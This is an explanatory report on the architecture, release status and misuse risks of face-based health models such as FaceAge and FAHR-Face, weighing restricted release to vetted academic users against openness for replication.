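# Restricted release of pre-trained face-analysis models to vetted academic users: replicability against misuse

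## What is a pre-trained face-analysis model, and which parts of it can be released?

A face-analysis model is a computer program that takes a photograph of a face and outputs information about the person, such as a name or an age. Nearly all current models are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, developers run example photographs through it and adjust the weights until the outputs come close to the known answers. A pre-trained model has already been through this process, so others can use or adapt it without repeating the training.

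Some research groups now build such models for medicine. FaceAge and its successor FAHR-Face, both from Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, estimate age from ordinary portrait photographs, and one version of FAHR-Face estimates a patient's risk of death. A group that has built a model like this can publish the weights, keep them private, or choose restricted release. Under restricted release, it gives the weights only to some people and on conditions, usually after vetting, which is a check of who the applicant is and what they intend to do. How much each option gives away depends on how the model works.

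### One photograph, step by step

FaceAge is a useful example because its code repository, published under the research group's account name, AIM-Harvard, documents each stage. The program first finds the face with a small detection network, which proposes boxes that might contain one, merges overlapping boxes, and uses facial landmarks to refine those that remain. The program then crops the picture to the final box, resizes it and puts the colour values on a standard scale.

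Many models also straighten the face at this point. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) describes SwinAge, a model designed for enrolment in India's Aadhaar identity system. SwinAge locates five points (the eye centres, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth), then rotates, shifts and scales the picture until they fit a fixed template 112 pixels square. With the same architecture and training data, alignment reduced the average error from 3.77 years to 2.94. Anyone who receives a model's weights without the code for these early steps therefore receives a worse model.

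The next part is the backbone, the large network that does most of the computation. It turns the cropped face into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises the face. In FaceAge, the list has 128 entries. Individual entries seldom have an identifiable meaning. Embeddings are informative when compared with one another, because training pushes faces that are alike in the relevant respect towards similar embeddings.

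The last step turns the embedding into an answer. FaceAge uses a linear layer, which multiplies each of the 128 numbers *e* by a learned weight *w*, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*:

estimated age = *b* + *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*₁₂₈*e*₁₂₈

In the group's demonstration, the model estimated a 62-year-old man's age at 63.25 years. The average error was 5.87 years over the whole development dataset and 4.09 years in the age range where the developers had checked the photographs by hand. For medical purposes, the quantity of interest is the gap between estimated and actual age, which the developers interpret as a sign of how fast a person has aged. A model that estimates risk can have the same structure, with a final layer that outputs a risk score instead of an age.

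### Recognising a person and inferring a trait

A program can recognize whose face a picture shows by comparing the embedding with other embeddings instead of passing it to a final layer. The comparison usually uses cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the program classifies the two photographs as showing the same person. Face-based inference instead estimates a trait, such as age, illness or risk of death, and needs no second photograph or name.

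The difference lies largely in what the backbone learned to separate. A network that has learned only to estimate age retains little of the information that distinguishes people of the same age. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, ran 14 networks through the same matching tests, with the threshold set so that 1% of pairs of strangers passed as matches. On the easiest test, a dedicated recognition network missed 0.23% of the pairs showing the same person, while the age estimators missed between 27% and 95%.

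Recognition networks are useful starting points for other face-analysis tasks because a network trained to tell millions of faces apart also learns features such as skin, bone structure and wrinkles. A developer can adapt it with modest effort by fine-tuning, which means training a pre-trained model further on a smaller set of examples for one task. FaceAge began as a recognition network. Its developers removed the layer that sorted faces by identity, attached new layers for age, and retrained the last 281 of the network's 426 layers on 56,304 photographs with known ages. For SwinAge, Athar and colleagues kept the recognition backbone's 28.9 million weights fixed and trained only the 7.1 million in the age-specific part. Training the backbone as well reduced the average error by only 0.03 years.

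*Age and Gender Estimation from Face and Ocular Smartphone Images* (2026) gives a cleaner measure of what the backbone contributes. The researchers trained one network design to sort faces into eight age groups, starting from different sets of weights. It chose the right group 34.2% of the time when it started from random weights, 48.7% from weights learned on general photographs of objects, and 56.8% from weights learned on face recognition. When the researchers froze the face-recognition weights and trained only the last layer, accuracy was still 55.5%, so almost all of the useful knowledge was there before the training on age.

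Paplham and Franc (2023), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, compared published methods and reached the compatible conclusion that the amount of pre-training data mattered most, and the choice of final layer or training objective much less. A foundation model is one pre-trained on a very large general collection so that it can later be adapted to several narrower tasks. According to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), the benefit of foundation models for face recognition is uncertain, since developers can get large training sets for that task anyway. Photographs linked to medical outcomes are much scarcer. Haugg, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*, pre-trained one backbone on about 40 million unlabelled faces and fine-tuned it separately for age and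 for survival, the latter on only 34,389 patients.

A backbone can therefore serve purposes that its developer never trained it for, including ones the developer dropped. Marshalkin tested this by attaching a small trainable module to the frozen features of a commercial age estimator and training the module on faces labelled by identity. The share of missed pairs fell from 27% to 2% on the easiest matching test, but stayed at 67% on photographs taken up to thirty years apart, which is too high to identify people. Marshalkin, who works for the company that sells the estimator, takes the result as evidence that age models cannot identify people. For a decision about release, the fall to 2% seems at least as important, because it came from someone who had the network and could add to it. SwinAge is built on a frozen recognition backbone. Marshalkin grants that such a model would keep the ability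 to identify people by construction, but maintains that no age estimator in deployed use works that way.

### The parts of a release

People speak of "releasing a model" as if it were one object. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts the pieces into access to the model itself, material for analysing its risks, and material for rebuilding it, and notes that the groups overlap. For a face model the separable pieces look roughly like this:

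| Part | What a recipient can do with it | What the recipient still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Judge the method and attempt to rebuild the model from the description | A working model, and often the small choices that made it work |
| Training code | Repeat the training, on the original images or on others | The images and, for a large model, the computing power |
| Training images | See whose faces went in and how reliable the labels are; train a different model | The recipe, and the finished model |
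| Backbone weights | Fine-tune for any trait for which the recipient has labelled photographs; with a recognition backbone, match faces | A final layer for the trait in question |
| Task-specific weights | Produce ages or risk scores for any photographs, in private | The original training images, and so a full account of the model's errors |
| Online service | Get answers for uploaded photographs while the operator permits it | Any view of the inside, and any guarantee that the service will stay the same |

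*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a scheme in which the Digital Public Goods Alliance and UNICEF point out that publishing training data does not by itself enable anyone to recreate the model. Backbone weights and task-specific weights, however, overlap. A file of task-specific weights normally holds the entire network, including the backbone, slightly altered by fine-tuning. A developer who publishes an age estimator but withholds its backbone has therefore probably still released a slightly altered copy of that backbone.

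### From fully closed to fully open

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed release a false dichotomy, and most writers on the subject now work with a scale. Solaiman's has six levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists seven. Both had other kinds of AI in view, but the steps carry over to face models with small changes:

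1. Fully closed. Only the developer can run the model, and outsiders see a paper at most.
2. Hosted use. A person uploads a photograph to a web page or an app and gets an age back.
3. Programmatic access. Outsiders send photographs from their own software, thousands at a time if the operator allows it. Some operators also let them fine-tune the model on the operator's machines.
4. Restricted release. Applicants who pass vetting receive the weights, often under a data use agreement, a signed contract that limits what they may do.
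5. Gated download. A web page asks for identity details or acceptance of terms before it hands over the file. Where a person reviews each request, this shades into restricted release; where nobody does, it is close to open.
6. Open weights. Anyone can download the file, though a licence may forbid some uses.
7. Fully open. Weights, training code and training images are all public, with no limits on use.

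Health models will rarely reach the last step, since hospitals cannot publish their patients' faces.

The numbered levels are not evenly spaced. With hosted use and programmatic access, which policy writers call structured access, the developer keeps the weights and can log requests, refuse some of them or shut the service down. From restricted release onwards, each recipient has a complete copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes publication of weights as irreversible. A hosting site can delete its file, which stops casual users, but copies on other people's disks remain. The same holds, on a smaller scale, for a file sent to twelve vetted laboratories. A contract can oblige them to delete it, but the developer has to trust that they did.

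Restricted release is also hard to place in these schemes because the safety report's table has no row for weights that only selected people may have. The table goes straight from fine-tuning on the developer's machines to download by anybody. Its scale measures how much of the model is released. Restricted release gives out as much of the model as open weights do, but to fewer people, so its safety depends almost entirely on who those people are.

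### What a check needs

Arguments for release often use the terms "reproducibility" and "replicability". The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) warns that different fields use these terms in contradictory ways. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results in a new study of the same question, with its own data. These definitions are now common.

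Suppose a hospital in Boston finds that cancer patients die sooner when the model estimates that they are older than they really are, and a laboratory in Lyon doubts the finding. To reproduce it, the Lyon group needs the Boston photographs and survival records, the weights, the code for cropping and for the statistics, and preferably the same software versions, since different versions shift the numbers slightly, according to AIM-Harvard's demonstration notebook. To replicate it, the group needs only the weights and the cropping code. It photographs its own patients, tracks their survival, and checks whether the same pattern appears, so the Boston hospital doesn't have to share its patients' photographs. If the French patients differ from the American ones in age or ancestry, the replication also tests what the National Academies call generalizability.

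On its project page for *FaceAge*, AIM-Harvard shares the code, the trained weights and links to the public training images, but withholds all clinical photographs to protect patients' privacy. Outsiders can therefore reproduce the technical tests on public faces, but not the survival finding, which they can only attempt to replicate on their own patients.

The Lyon group could train its own model from the paper without the weights. Agreement between the two models would be strong evidence for the paper's claim, but disagreement would be hard to interpret. AIM-Harvard found that versions of FaceAge with extra fine-tuning often estimated healthy people's ages to within three years, better than the original, but typically predicted patients' survival less well. The group's own model might likewise estimate age better and still miss the effect, and nobody could tell whether the claim or the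 new model was wrong. Testing the original model therefore requires its weights.

Using the weights file takes little effort or computing power. NIH's *FaceAge* page, a guide for users of a computing cluster at the US National Institutes of Health, gives one command that downloads the weights and another that turns a set of photographs into a table of ages. AIM-Harvard ran the model on 2,547 photographs in about 31 minutes on a desktop computer's ordinary processor. Both procedures work regardless of who is in the photographs or whether they consented. The file that a rival laboratory needs to test a claim also lets anyone apply the model to strangers. A developer can't withhold it from people who would do that without also withholding it from the laboratory, unless there is some way to tell them apart beforehand.

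## What have developers of face-based health models released, and to whom?

AIM-Harvard offers the trained weights of its first model, FaceAge, on a public page. It has been more cautious with the successor family, FAHR-Face. The group's June 2025 preprint and a repository page stored in May 2026 describe slightly different release plans for that family. It is unclear who has been able to get the FAHR-Face weights since the journal article appeared on 19 October 2026. The group may be more cautious partly because one of the newer models predicts death directly.

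### FaceAge

Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues (2025) presented FaceAge in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to AIM-Harvard's project page, the group developed the model on the faces of 58,851 healthy people and tested it on 6,196 cancer patients from institutions on both sides of the Atlantic. The 58,851 figure is the sum of the 56,304 photographs used in the retraining and the 2,547 in the group's public demonstration, so it probably includes some test images.

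The cancer patients looked older than their age on average, and those who looked older tended to die sooner. The group also tested the model as an aid to doctors by having physicians and researchers judge whether each of 100 patients in palliative care would still be alive after six months, first without FaceAge's output and then with it. According to 虎嗅网's *看面相断生死，AI居然真做到了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the group's work, the output raised the AUC of their judgements from 0.74 to 0.80. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The gain is useful if it can be replicated, but 100 patients is a small sample.

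The developers interpret the model's output as biological age, which the Lancet's press release (in Scimex's *Training AI to predict a cancer patient's biological age could help predict*) defines as the rate at which a person's cells and tissues age. AIM-Harvard supports this interpretation with a gene analysis in which FaceAge, but not actual age, was associated with the molecular mechanisms of senescence (the state in which cells stop dividing). Miroslaw Bober, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, disagrees with the label. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study testing an AI tool using a face photograph*, which concerns the newer models, he points out that the software estimates age from appearance and does not measure any underlying ageing process.

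The project page sets no condition on who may download the FaceAge weights. It still lists the paper as under review, which suggests that the group was offering the weights before publication. The group trained and validated FaceAge for people aged 60 and over, which is a limitation for anyone using the weights.

### FAHR-Face and the two models built on it

Haugg and colleagues trained FAHR-Face, the shared backbone, as a masked autoencoder. The training program cuts each face image, 112 pixels square, into small patches and hides 75% of them at random. An encoder turns the visible patches into numbers, a decoder uses those numbers to predict the hidden pixels, and the program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. This method requires no labels, so the group could use more than 40 million faces from WebFace260M, a public collection of images of about four million people. Researchers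 assembled that collection for face recognition, but FAHR-Face's training ignored the identities.

To build FAHR-FaceAge, which estimates age, the group fine-tuned the backbone on 749,935 public photographs with known ages. They did this in two stages, balancing the second so that no age group dominated. Linde (2026), in *AI model finds facial clues to estimate mortality risk in cancer patients*, gives 743,152 photographs for the published version. On a public test set, the model's estimates were off by an average of 5.1 years (the mean absolute error), compared with 6.92 years for a network of the same general type that started from random weights.

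FAHR-FaceSurvival outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. It was trained on 34,389 photographs of patients who had received radiotherapy at the Boston hospitals and records of how long each patient lived. Training penalised the network when someone who died sooner received a lower score than someone who lived longer. The score therefore ranks patients but is not a probability of death, and Bober stresses that nobody has validated it as one.

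The group tested the survival model on 3,822 patients whose photographs it had kept out of training, and both models on 4,892 patients at Maastro, a radiotherapy clinic in the Netherlands. It also tested the age model on all 38,211 Boston patients, since that model had not been trained on them.

### How well they predict

Most of the results are hazard ratios. A patient's hazard is the rate of death at a given moment among patients who are still alive. The usual way to estimate it is a Cox model:

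*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline hazard that changes over time, each *x* is a fact about the patient, such as age or the model's score, and each *β* is a number fitted to the data. The hazard ratio for a fact is exp(*β*), the factor that multiplies the hazard when *x* increases by one unit. A ratio of 1 means no association. An adjusted ratio comes from a model that also includes other facts, to separate the score's association with the hazard from theirs. For the Boston patients, Haugg and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race and ethnicity, cancer site, whether treatment was intended to cure, year of treatment and radiation technique.

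Boston patients whom the age model estimated to be at least five years older than they were had an adjusted hazard 1.21 times that of everyone else. Those who looked at least five years younger had 0.83 times the hazard of the rest. Smokers, heavy drinkers and drug users looked older, and the gap grew with the amount smoked.

These associations are statistically solid, but the gap is poor at predicting which patients will die sooner. The researchers measured this with the C-index. Among pairs of patients where it is known who died first, this is the share in which the model assigned that patient the higher risk, so 0.5 is again no better than chance. The gap from FAHR-FaceAge scored 0.57 on its own, and the gap from the older FaceAge scored 0.52. Among the Dutch patients aged 60 and over, the AUC for death within three months was 0.66 with FAHR-FaceAge, 0.64 with FaceAge and 0.63 with the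 patient's actual age.

The survival model does much better, with a C-index of 0.72 in the Boston test group. The preprint's headline hazard ratio is 3.22, which the abstract describes as a comparison of the highest-risk and lowest-risk quartiles. According to EconoTimes' *Face-Photo AI Model Sorts Cancer Patients by Survival Risk in Study* (2026), these quartiles are ranges of the score rather than quarters of the patients. The ratio compares scores of at least 0.75 with scores below 0.25, and its 95% confidence interval is 2.69 to 3.85. 虎嗅网 reports a ratio of 3.23 in the published version. Within 90 days of the photograph, 64 of the 122 patients who scored highest had died (52.5%), compared with 20 of the 975 who scored lowest (2.1%).

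Haugg and colleagues also trained a survival model on the patient photographs without the backbone, and it reached a C-index of 0.66. Its improvement over chance was roughly three quarters as large as with the backbone. For a decision about release, this suggests that the scarce resource is a large set of patient photographs with dates of death. A hospital system with such a set could build a weaker version of the survival model from scratch.

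The survival model performed worse in the Netherlands than in Boston. Each 0.1 rise in its score was associated with an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.17 in Boston and 1.086 at Maastro, even though the Dutch analysis adjusted only for age, sex and cancer site. Over half the scale, that compounds to about 2.2 times the hazard in Boston and 1.5 times at Maastro. The age model also overestimated the Dutch patients' ages by 4.7 years on average, and it classed 46.8% of them as looking at least five years too old, against 33.0% in Boston. The Dutch patients may really have aged more, or the clinic's camera and lighting may have made everyone look a few years older. In the second case, a cut-off chosen in Boston would mislabel many patients in Maastricht, and any hospital that wanted to use the model would first have to check it on its own photographs.

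The two scores are only weakly correlated (0.16 among the Dutch patients). The age model relies mostly on the folds beside the mouth, the forehead and the temples, and the survival model on the area under the eyes and the bridge of the nose. The developers conclude that the scores complement each other, which is true statistically, but the practical gain from combining them looks small. They compared Cox models by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra terms, so lower values are better. For the Dutch patients, the value was 26,602 with the age gap alone, 26,563 with the survival score alone and 26,560 with both. Nearly all of the prognostic information is in FAHR-FaceSurvival, so its weights matter most to anyone who wants to predict death, whether or not they mean to help the patient.

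Some results need outside testing. The Boston test group was 87.6% White. The confidence interval for the survival model's hazard ratio among Hispanic patients, 0.93 to 30.73, is too wide to be informative. Bober notes that among Black patients, after adjustment, the survival score was significantly associated with survival but the age gap was not. He adds that the study did not measure doctors' assessments of their patients' general health, so it cannot show that the software adds anything to them. The preprint also reports higher survival-risk scores for women (0.357) than for men (0.214). This is unexpected because women with cancer generally live longer than men, and it may reflect the mix of patients, a flaw in the model or an error in the text. A group with the model weights and data from its own patients could find the cause fairly quickly.

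### What the group promised, and when

Haugg and colleagues posted the preprint on 17 June 2025. In its code statement, they promised to publish the training code for all three models after journal publication, and to make the weights of FAHR-Face and FAHR-FaceAge public. They did not mention the weights of FAHR-FaceSurvival or explain why they left them out.

There are several possible reasons. The preprint's discussion calls for regulation and governance to prevent misuse, although it does not connect this to the weights. The survival model is also the only one of the three trained on photographs of patients. An ethics board had waived the need for their consent, and the group could not share the photographs. A hospital might well hesitate to publish a model trained on them even if it had no particular misuse in mind. The patents also make a commercial explanation plausible.

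A copy of the code repository from 30 May 2026 shows that the group had by then published the code, ahead of the journal article, but not the weights. The code includes a script that finds and crops the faces in a folder of photographs, then scores them for age and survival, taking under five seconds a picture on an ordinary processor. A user who obtained the weight files would only have to put them in the right directory to run the script.

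On that page the group promised to release "pretrained checkpoints upon publication" without specifying which ones. Immediately afterwards, it told anyone with access to "internal weights" how to name three files, including one for the survival model. This could mean that all three files would become public, which would go beyond the preprint. The list may equally be a note for colleagues who already had the files.

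The repository page described the software as intended for academic research and prohibited any use for discrimination, surveillance or harmful applications. It licensed the code under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, and the weights under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. The Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy, adapt and share the weights for non-commercial purposes, provided that they credit the source and keep the same licence on whatever they share.

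These terms are much looser than restricted release. The licence does not require recipients to be academics. A private person who wanted to score a neighbour's photograph would have no commercial purpose, so only the notice about harmful applications would apply, and it is doubtful that anyone could enforce the notice or the licence. The licence also permits redistribution, so a vetted laboratory that received the file on these terms could lawfully post it online. To control who holds the weights, a group would need a contract that forbids recipients to pass them on.

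The article of 19 October 2026 met the condition that both announcements had set. It remains unclear whether the group then posted all three files, posted only the two that the preprint had promised, or began giving weights to approved academic users, and what reason it gave for its choice. The last option would withdraw the preprint's promise of public weights for the backbone and the age model, which had left only the survival model restricted. It would also protect the survival model more than the other two. The training code is public, and so are the images behind the backbone and the age model, so a well-equipped outsider could train close substitutes for both. An outsider couldn't do the same for the survival model without the Boston patients' photographs, which no outsider has.

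Anyone who receives the weights will need to know which version they have. The published study reports 34,363 training patients and 3,820 test patients, slightly fewer than the preprint, and it also has fewer age-labelled images. If the group retrained the models after removing the missing images, the two versions have different weights, and a laboratory that failed to match a published number could not be sure why.

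HospiMedica's *Facial Image Analysis Tracks Biological Aging, Predicts Cancer Outcomes* (2026) describes the group's Face Aging Rate, which uses series of photographs to track ageing over time and sort cancer patients by survival. The terms for sharing that study's code are likewise unclear. But someone who has the weights of an age model and two dated photographs of a person can calculate a basic version of the rate without any further release, by subtracting one age estimate from the other and dividing by the years between the photographs.

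### The patents and the public website

In the preprint, three of the developers disclosed that Mass General Brigham had filed provisional patents on two "next-generation facial health algorithms". They did not name the algorithms, but FAHR-FaceAge and FAHR-FaceSurvival are the most likely candidates. A US provisional application holds a filing date for a year while the applicant decides whether to file in full. 杨 (2026) reports in *AI仅凭一张面部照片即可估算癌症患者死亡风险* that the hospital has filed patent applications on its face-health algorithms, but does not specify whether these are still the provisional ones.

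In an abstract for the 2025 World Medical Innovation Forum, Raymond Mak, one of the two senior researchers, proposed building both models into electronic health records and patient apps as "digital vital signs" for use in clinics and at home.

A patent protects the right to sell an invention whose workings are public, so the hospital could hold patents and still publish the weights. But it is hard to control how others use published weights, and an owner who hopes to sell a model has a reason to withhold them that is unrelated to misuse. Limiting access to non-commercial or academic users serves both safety and business aims, so it is weak evidence of either motive. The terms on which the hospital licenses the models to companies would be better evidence, because a developer worried about insurers, unlike one protecting a market, would refuse to sell to them.

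The public can already use one of the models. Visitors to the FaceAge Research Study website sign a consent form, answer a short survey, take or upload a photograph and receive an age estimate by email. Mass General Brigham's *AI facial health recognition tools help physicians assess age and survival risk* (2026) invites the public to take part and says the uploads will help researchers improve and validate their measures. An ethics board has approved the study, which is for adults. AIM-Harvard states on the site that it trained the model on nearly 750,000 photographs. That figure fits FAHR-FaceAge and is far too high for FaceAge, so the site appears to run the newer model under the older name.

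If so, by May 2026 any adult with an email address could use a model whose weights the group had not yet released. This is consistent with withholding the weights, because a website that handles one upload at a time is no use for screening a million strangers. Offering the website suggests that the group sees little harm in estimating the age of a single face. None of the four steps listed on the site checks that the photograph shows the person who signed up, and AIM-Harvard encourages visitors to upload existing pictures from different stages of life.

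The group also invites people to return each day to see how sleep, stress and daily activities affect the result. Bober considers such claims premature, because the FAHR-Face study did not test tracking over time and a smile or different lighting shifted the age estimate by about two years on average. The arrangement has an advantage for the researchers over releasing the weights, because each visitor gives them a photograph and survey answers they can use.

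The website does not offer the survival model, FAHR-FaceSurvival. Rice (2026), in *AI analyzes a single photo to predict cancer patients' risk of death*, notes that the public can try only one of the two tools. The group also left the survival model out when it promised in the preprint to release weights. These two omissions are the best available sign that the group regards a forecast of death as more sensitive than an estimate of age, though it has not given this as its reason for either decision.

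### Other face-based health models

Other groups also develop face-based health models, so AIM-Harvard's choices alone will not determine what is available. In *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos*, a separate group reports that people who look older than their age in photographs have a higher risk of death from all causes. In February 2026, according to 虎嗅网, researchers at the University of Copenhagen and elsewhere posted a preprint on 27,660 emergency patients photographed with a phone. Their model identified some patients whom the standard triage system had rated as less urgent but who were more likely to die.

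*A Facial Foundation Model for Clinical Biomarker Prediction and Real‐World Mobile Deployment* describes MedicalFaceFound, the model most similar to FAHR-Face. Its developers pre-trained this backbone on over 10 million images and used it to estimate 62 biomarkers, mostly ones that a laboratory would measure in blood. In four outside groups of patients, the median correlation between estimate and measurement was 0.172, so the typical estimate accounted for about 3% of the variation between people. Correlations were highest for red blood cell count, HDL cholesterol and a measure of kidney function, at between 0.43 and 0.48, so those estimates accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation.

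| Model | Photographs used | Code | Weights | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceAge | 58,851, public | Public | Public | None stated on the project page |
| FAHR-Face (backbone) | Over 40 million, public | Public | Promised in 2025; not public in May 2026; later status not established | Non-commercial licence; notice against discrimination and surveillance |
| FAHR-FaceAge | About 750,000 with known ages, public | Public | As for the backbone; estimates available on a website | As for the backbone |
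| FAHR-FaceSurvival | 34,389 of patients, private | Public | Absent from the 2025 promise; not public in May 2026; later status not established | As for the backbone |
| MedicalFaceFound | Over 10 million | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Copenhagen emergency model | 27,660 patients | Not established | Not established | Not established |

MedicalFaceFound kept its predictive performance when its developers fine-tuned it on only 400 labelled samples. A small clinic or an employer with a medical department could assemble that many. The Boston group was ready to publish the backbone of FAHR-Face in 2025. If that model adapts as easily, a recipient would need no more than 400 labelled samples to build a new health predictor. The MedicalFaceFound team also showed that its model could work as a smartphone application. If such an app runs the model on the phone rather than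 on a server, every user receives a copy of the weights.

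## What harm could someone do with such a model?

Fears about models like FaceAge are best supported in insurance, because life insurers already scan applicants' faces for signs of ill health. For other misuses, the evidence comes mostly from different kinds of face analysis or from experiments. Biometric Update's *FaceAge biometric tool assesses how old you look* warned that people could invoke the model's objectivity for ideological ends outside the hospital, and raised the prospect of eugenics. A warning that broad is hard to weigh in a decision about release. The table lists five more specific misuses, some of which are already illegal in some countries.

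| Route | Who does what | Who suffers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying strangers | Police or a private person match a photograph against a collection of named faces | Someone who wanted to stay anonymous, such as a protester | Documented for face recognition; health models add little |
| Sorting by ethnicity or presumed sexual orientation | A shop or a hostile government runs a classifier on camera images | Members of a minority, and people mistaken for them | Documented for ethnicity in advertising; feared for orientation |
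| Pricing life insurance | An insurer estimates health or lifespan from an applicant's face | Applicants who look ill, rightly or wrongly | Documented for scans that applicants take themselves; feared for photographs found elsewhere |
| Screening job applicants | An employer scores interview videos or profile pictures | Applicants whose faces score badly | Documented for job interviews; feared for health |
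| Exposing an illness | A journalist, rival or relative runs a model on someone's photograph and spreads the result | The person in the photograph | A researcher has published lifespan forecasts for public figures; malicious use is feared |

### Identifying and sorting people

To identify a stranger, someone needs a recognition network and a collection of named photographs. Biometric Update reports that US Customs and Border Protection has extended mobile face recognition to local police through an app called Mobile Identify. A health model would add little to this kind of identification. Even the age estimator that Marshalkin adapted for matching was too inaccurate to identify people, and dedicated recognition networks are far more accurate. But after a match, someone with the health model can add an estimate of the person's age or survival to their name.

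Businesses already sort people by ethnicity. *A megastudy on the predictability of personal information from facial images* (Tkachenko and Jedidi, 2023) cites the company Face-Six, whose technology US shopping malls use to estimate customers' age, gender and ethnicity and show them targeted advertisements on the spot. Unwanted advertisements do little harm, but a landlord or a police force could use the same kind of software to treat people differently. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) describes a precedent from 1937, when the zoology department of Stellenbosch University in South Africa measured the bodies of 133 men classed as "coloured". According to Leuner, such work ultimately led to these people being recognised as a separate racial group, to whom the apartheid state could apply its laws.

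Sorting by presumed sexual orientation could be deadlier, since at least eight countries punished homosexuality or homosexual acts with death when Leuner wrote. The evidence here is experimental, and much of it is disputed. But even an inaccurate classifier would be dangerous, because the police could arrest a man it labelled gay whether or not he is.

### Insurers and employers

In New Zealand, people who apply to Chubb Life can scan their faces with a smartphone for 45 seconds. The software measures light reflected from the skin to assess the risk of common conditions such as heart disease and diabetes. Chubb Life's *Life Lens Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the insurer then uses the result to decide which questions an applicant has to answer. Chubb Life says that 40% of applications since the launch have had a more tailored process. It also says that the software stores no images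 and that the health data are destroyed after 30 days.

Other insurers use similar tools. NuraLogix is working with 10 to 15 US life insurers, whose applicants take a 30-second scan, according to InsuranceNewsNet's article *NuraLogix*. In South Africa, the insurer Momentum reads applicants' heart rate and other vital signs through a phone camera, Bizcommunity reports. Lyfery, a digital life insurer, uses a face scan in its pricing. It measures blood pressure with the scan and offers discounts of up to 50% tied to healthy habits, according to *Redefining life insurance* by Shen AI, which supplies the scan.

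In all these cases the applicant knowingly takes part in the scan. NuraLogix's method also needs video, because it infers blood flow from the light that different layers of skin reflect. FaceAge and FAHR-Face need only a still photograph, which an insurer could copy from a social media page without asking.

Businesses have also used estimates from still photographs. Lapetus Solutions, a North Carolina company, combined facial analysis with other data to estimate life expectancy. Its co-founder said in Fox Business' *How Your Selfie Could Affect Your Life Insurance* that several life insurers were testing the technology, but the company would not name them. PYMNTS's *The Magic Of Selfies In Life Insurance* describes a website called SelfieQuote that used Lapetus's technology to estimate a potential customer's age, weight and body mass index from a selfie. It is unclear whether any insurer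 went on to set premiums from a photograph.

In *Estimating Remaining Lifespan from the Face*, Fekrazad (2023) suggests that life insurers could use a face-analysis model alongside mortality tables and medical examinations to set premiums. Fekrazad collected 24,167 photographs of people who had since died, mostly from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and fine-tuned a face-recognition network to predict how many years each person had left when the picture was taken. The average error was 8.3 years. That is hard to judge without knowing how accurate a prediction from age and sex alone would have been, since most of the model's accuracy may come from detecting age.

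Employers have used face analysis to judge character. The video-interview company HireVue offered facial analysis to help employers choose between candidates, but stopped after a public backlash, according to Tkachenko and Jedidi. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) estimated the personalities of 96,000 MBA graduates from their photographs. The scores predicted pay and career advancement about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. They warn of "growing use in industry screening". In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can your face predict your salary*, Guenzel urges particular care where the technology "relies on traits that individuals can't easily change".

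A personality score derived from a face can predict pay without measuring personality. If employers already favour certain faces, a model that learns this preference will predict salaries, and an employer who adopts it will repeat the favouritism. Health scores would give employers a further motive to use such models, because staff who fall ill cost them money. It is unclear whether any employer has tried to estimate applicants' health or lifespan from their faces, and an employer that had would have little reason to disclose it.

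### Exposing an illness

Fekrazad also ran the lifespan model on recent photographs of the living US presidents and published the forecasts. The presidents are public figures and the model is crude, but anyone with the weights of a better model could run it on photographs of an election candidate, a colleague or a former partner without anyone else knowing.

FAHR-FaceSurvival would be a poor tool for this at present. It was trained on patients receiving radiotherapy, so nobody knows what its score means for a person without cancer, but a newspaper might print the score anyway.

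Experts who doubt the medical value of these models have asked what a photograph adds to what doctors know. *Predicting cancer survival from a single selfie?* (Schwitzer, 2026) reproduces a comment from Suchi Saria, who directs a machine learning and healthcare laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. She wants to see the best prediction from the information clinicians already have, and then how much the facial model improves it. Even if the improvement is very small, the model could be dangerous if other people used it. An oncologist has scans, blood tests and a conversation with the patient, but a neighbour or an employer may have only the photograph, so they could learn much more from the same score than the doctor does.

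### What a face gives away

How well any of this would work depends on how much a photograph reveals. Studies of single traits are a poor guide, because researchers tend to pick traits they expect to be predictable and may leave failures unpublished. Tkachenko and Jedidi therefore tested 349 yes-or-no facts about people at once. Between November 2018 and February 2019, 969 people, about three quarters of them women, answered their long questionnaire and submitted three photographs of themselves.

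Two neural networks, one trained for face recognition, turned each of the 2,646 usable photographs into 4,096 numbers, which the researchers compressed to 500. A linear model then predicted each fact from those 500. The researchers trained the whole system on four fifths of the people, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with different splits.

The photographs predicted 82 of the 349 facts (23%) better than chance, though about four of these are probably false positives. The 82 included age, gender and race, but also religious background, neuroticism and a preference for Donald Trump over Hillary Clinton. Emotions, lifestyle and economic outlook were harder to predict.

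Much of what a machine can infer from a face follows from age, gender and race, which any passer-by can see. From people's stated age, gender and race alone, the researchers could predict 92 facts. Adding the photographs raised that number to 127, but raised the average AUC only from 0.577 to 0.586.

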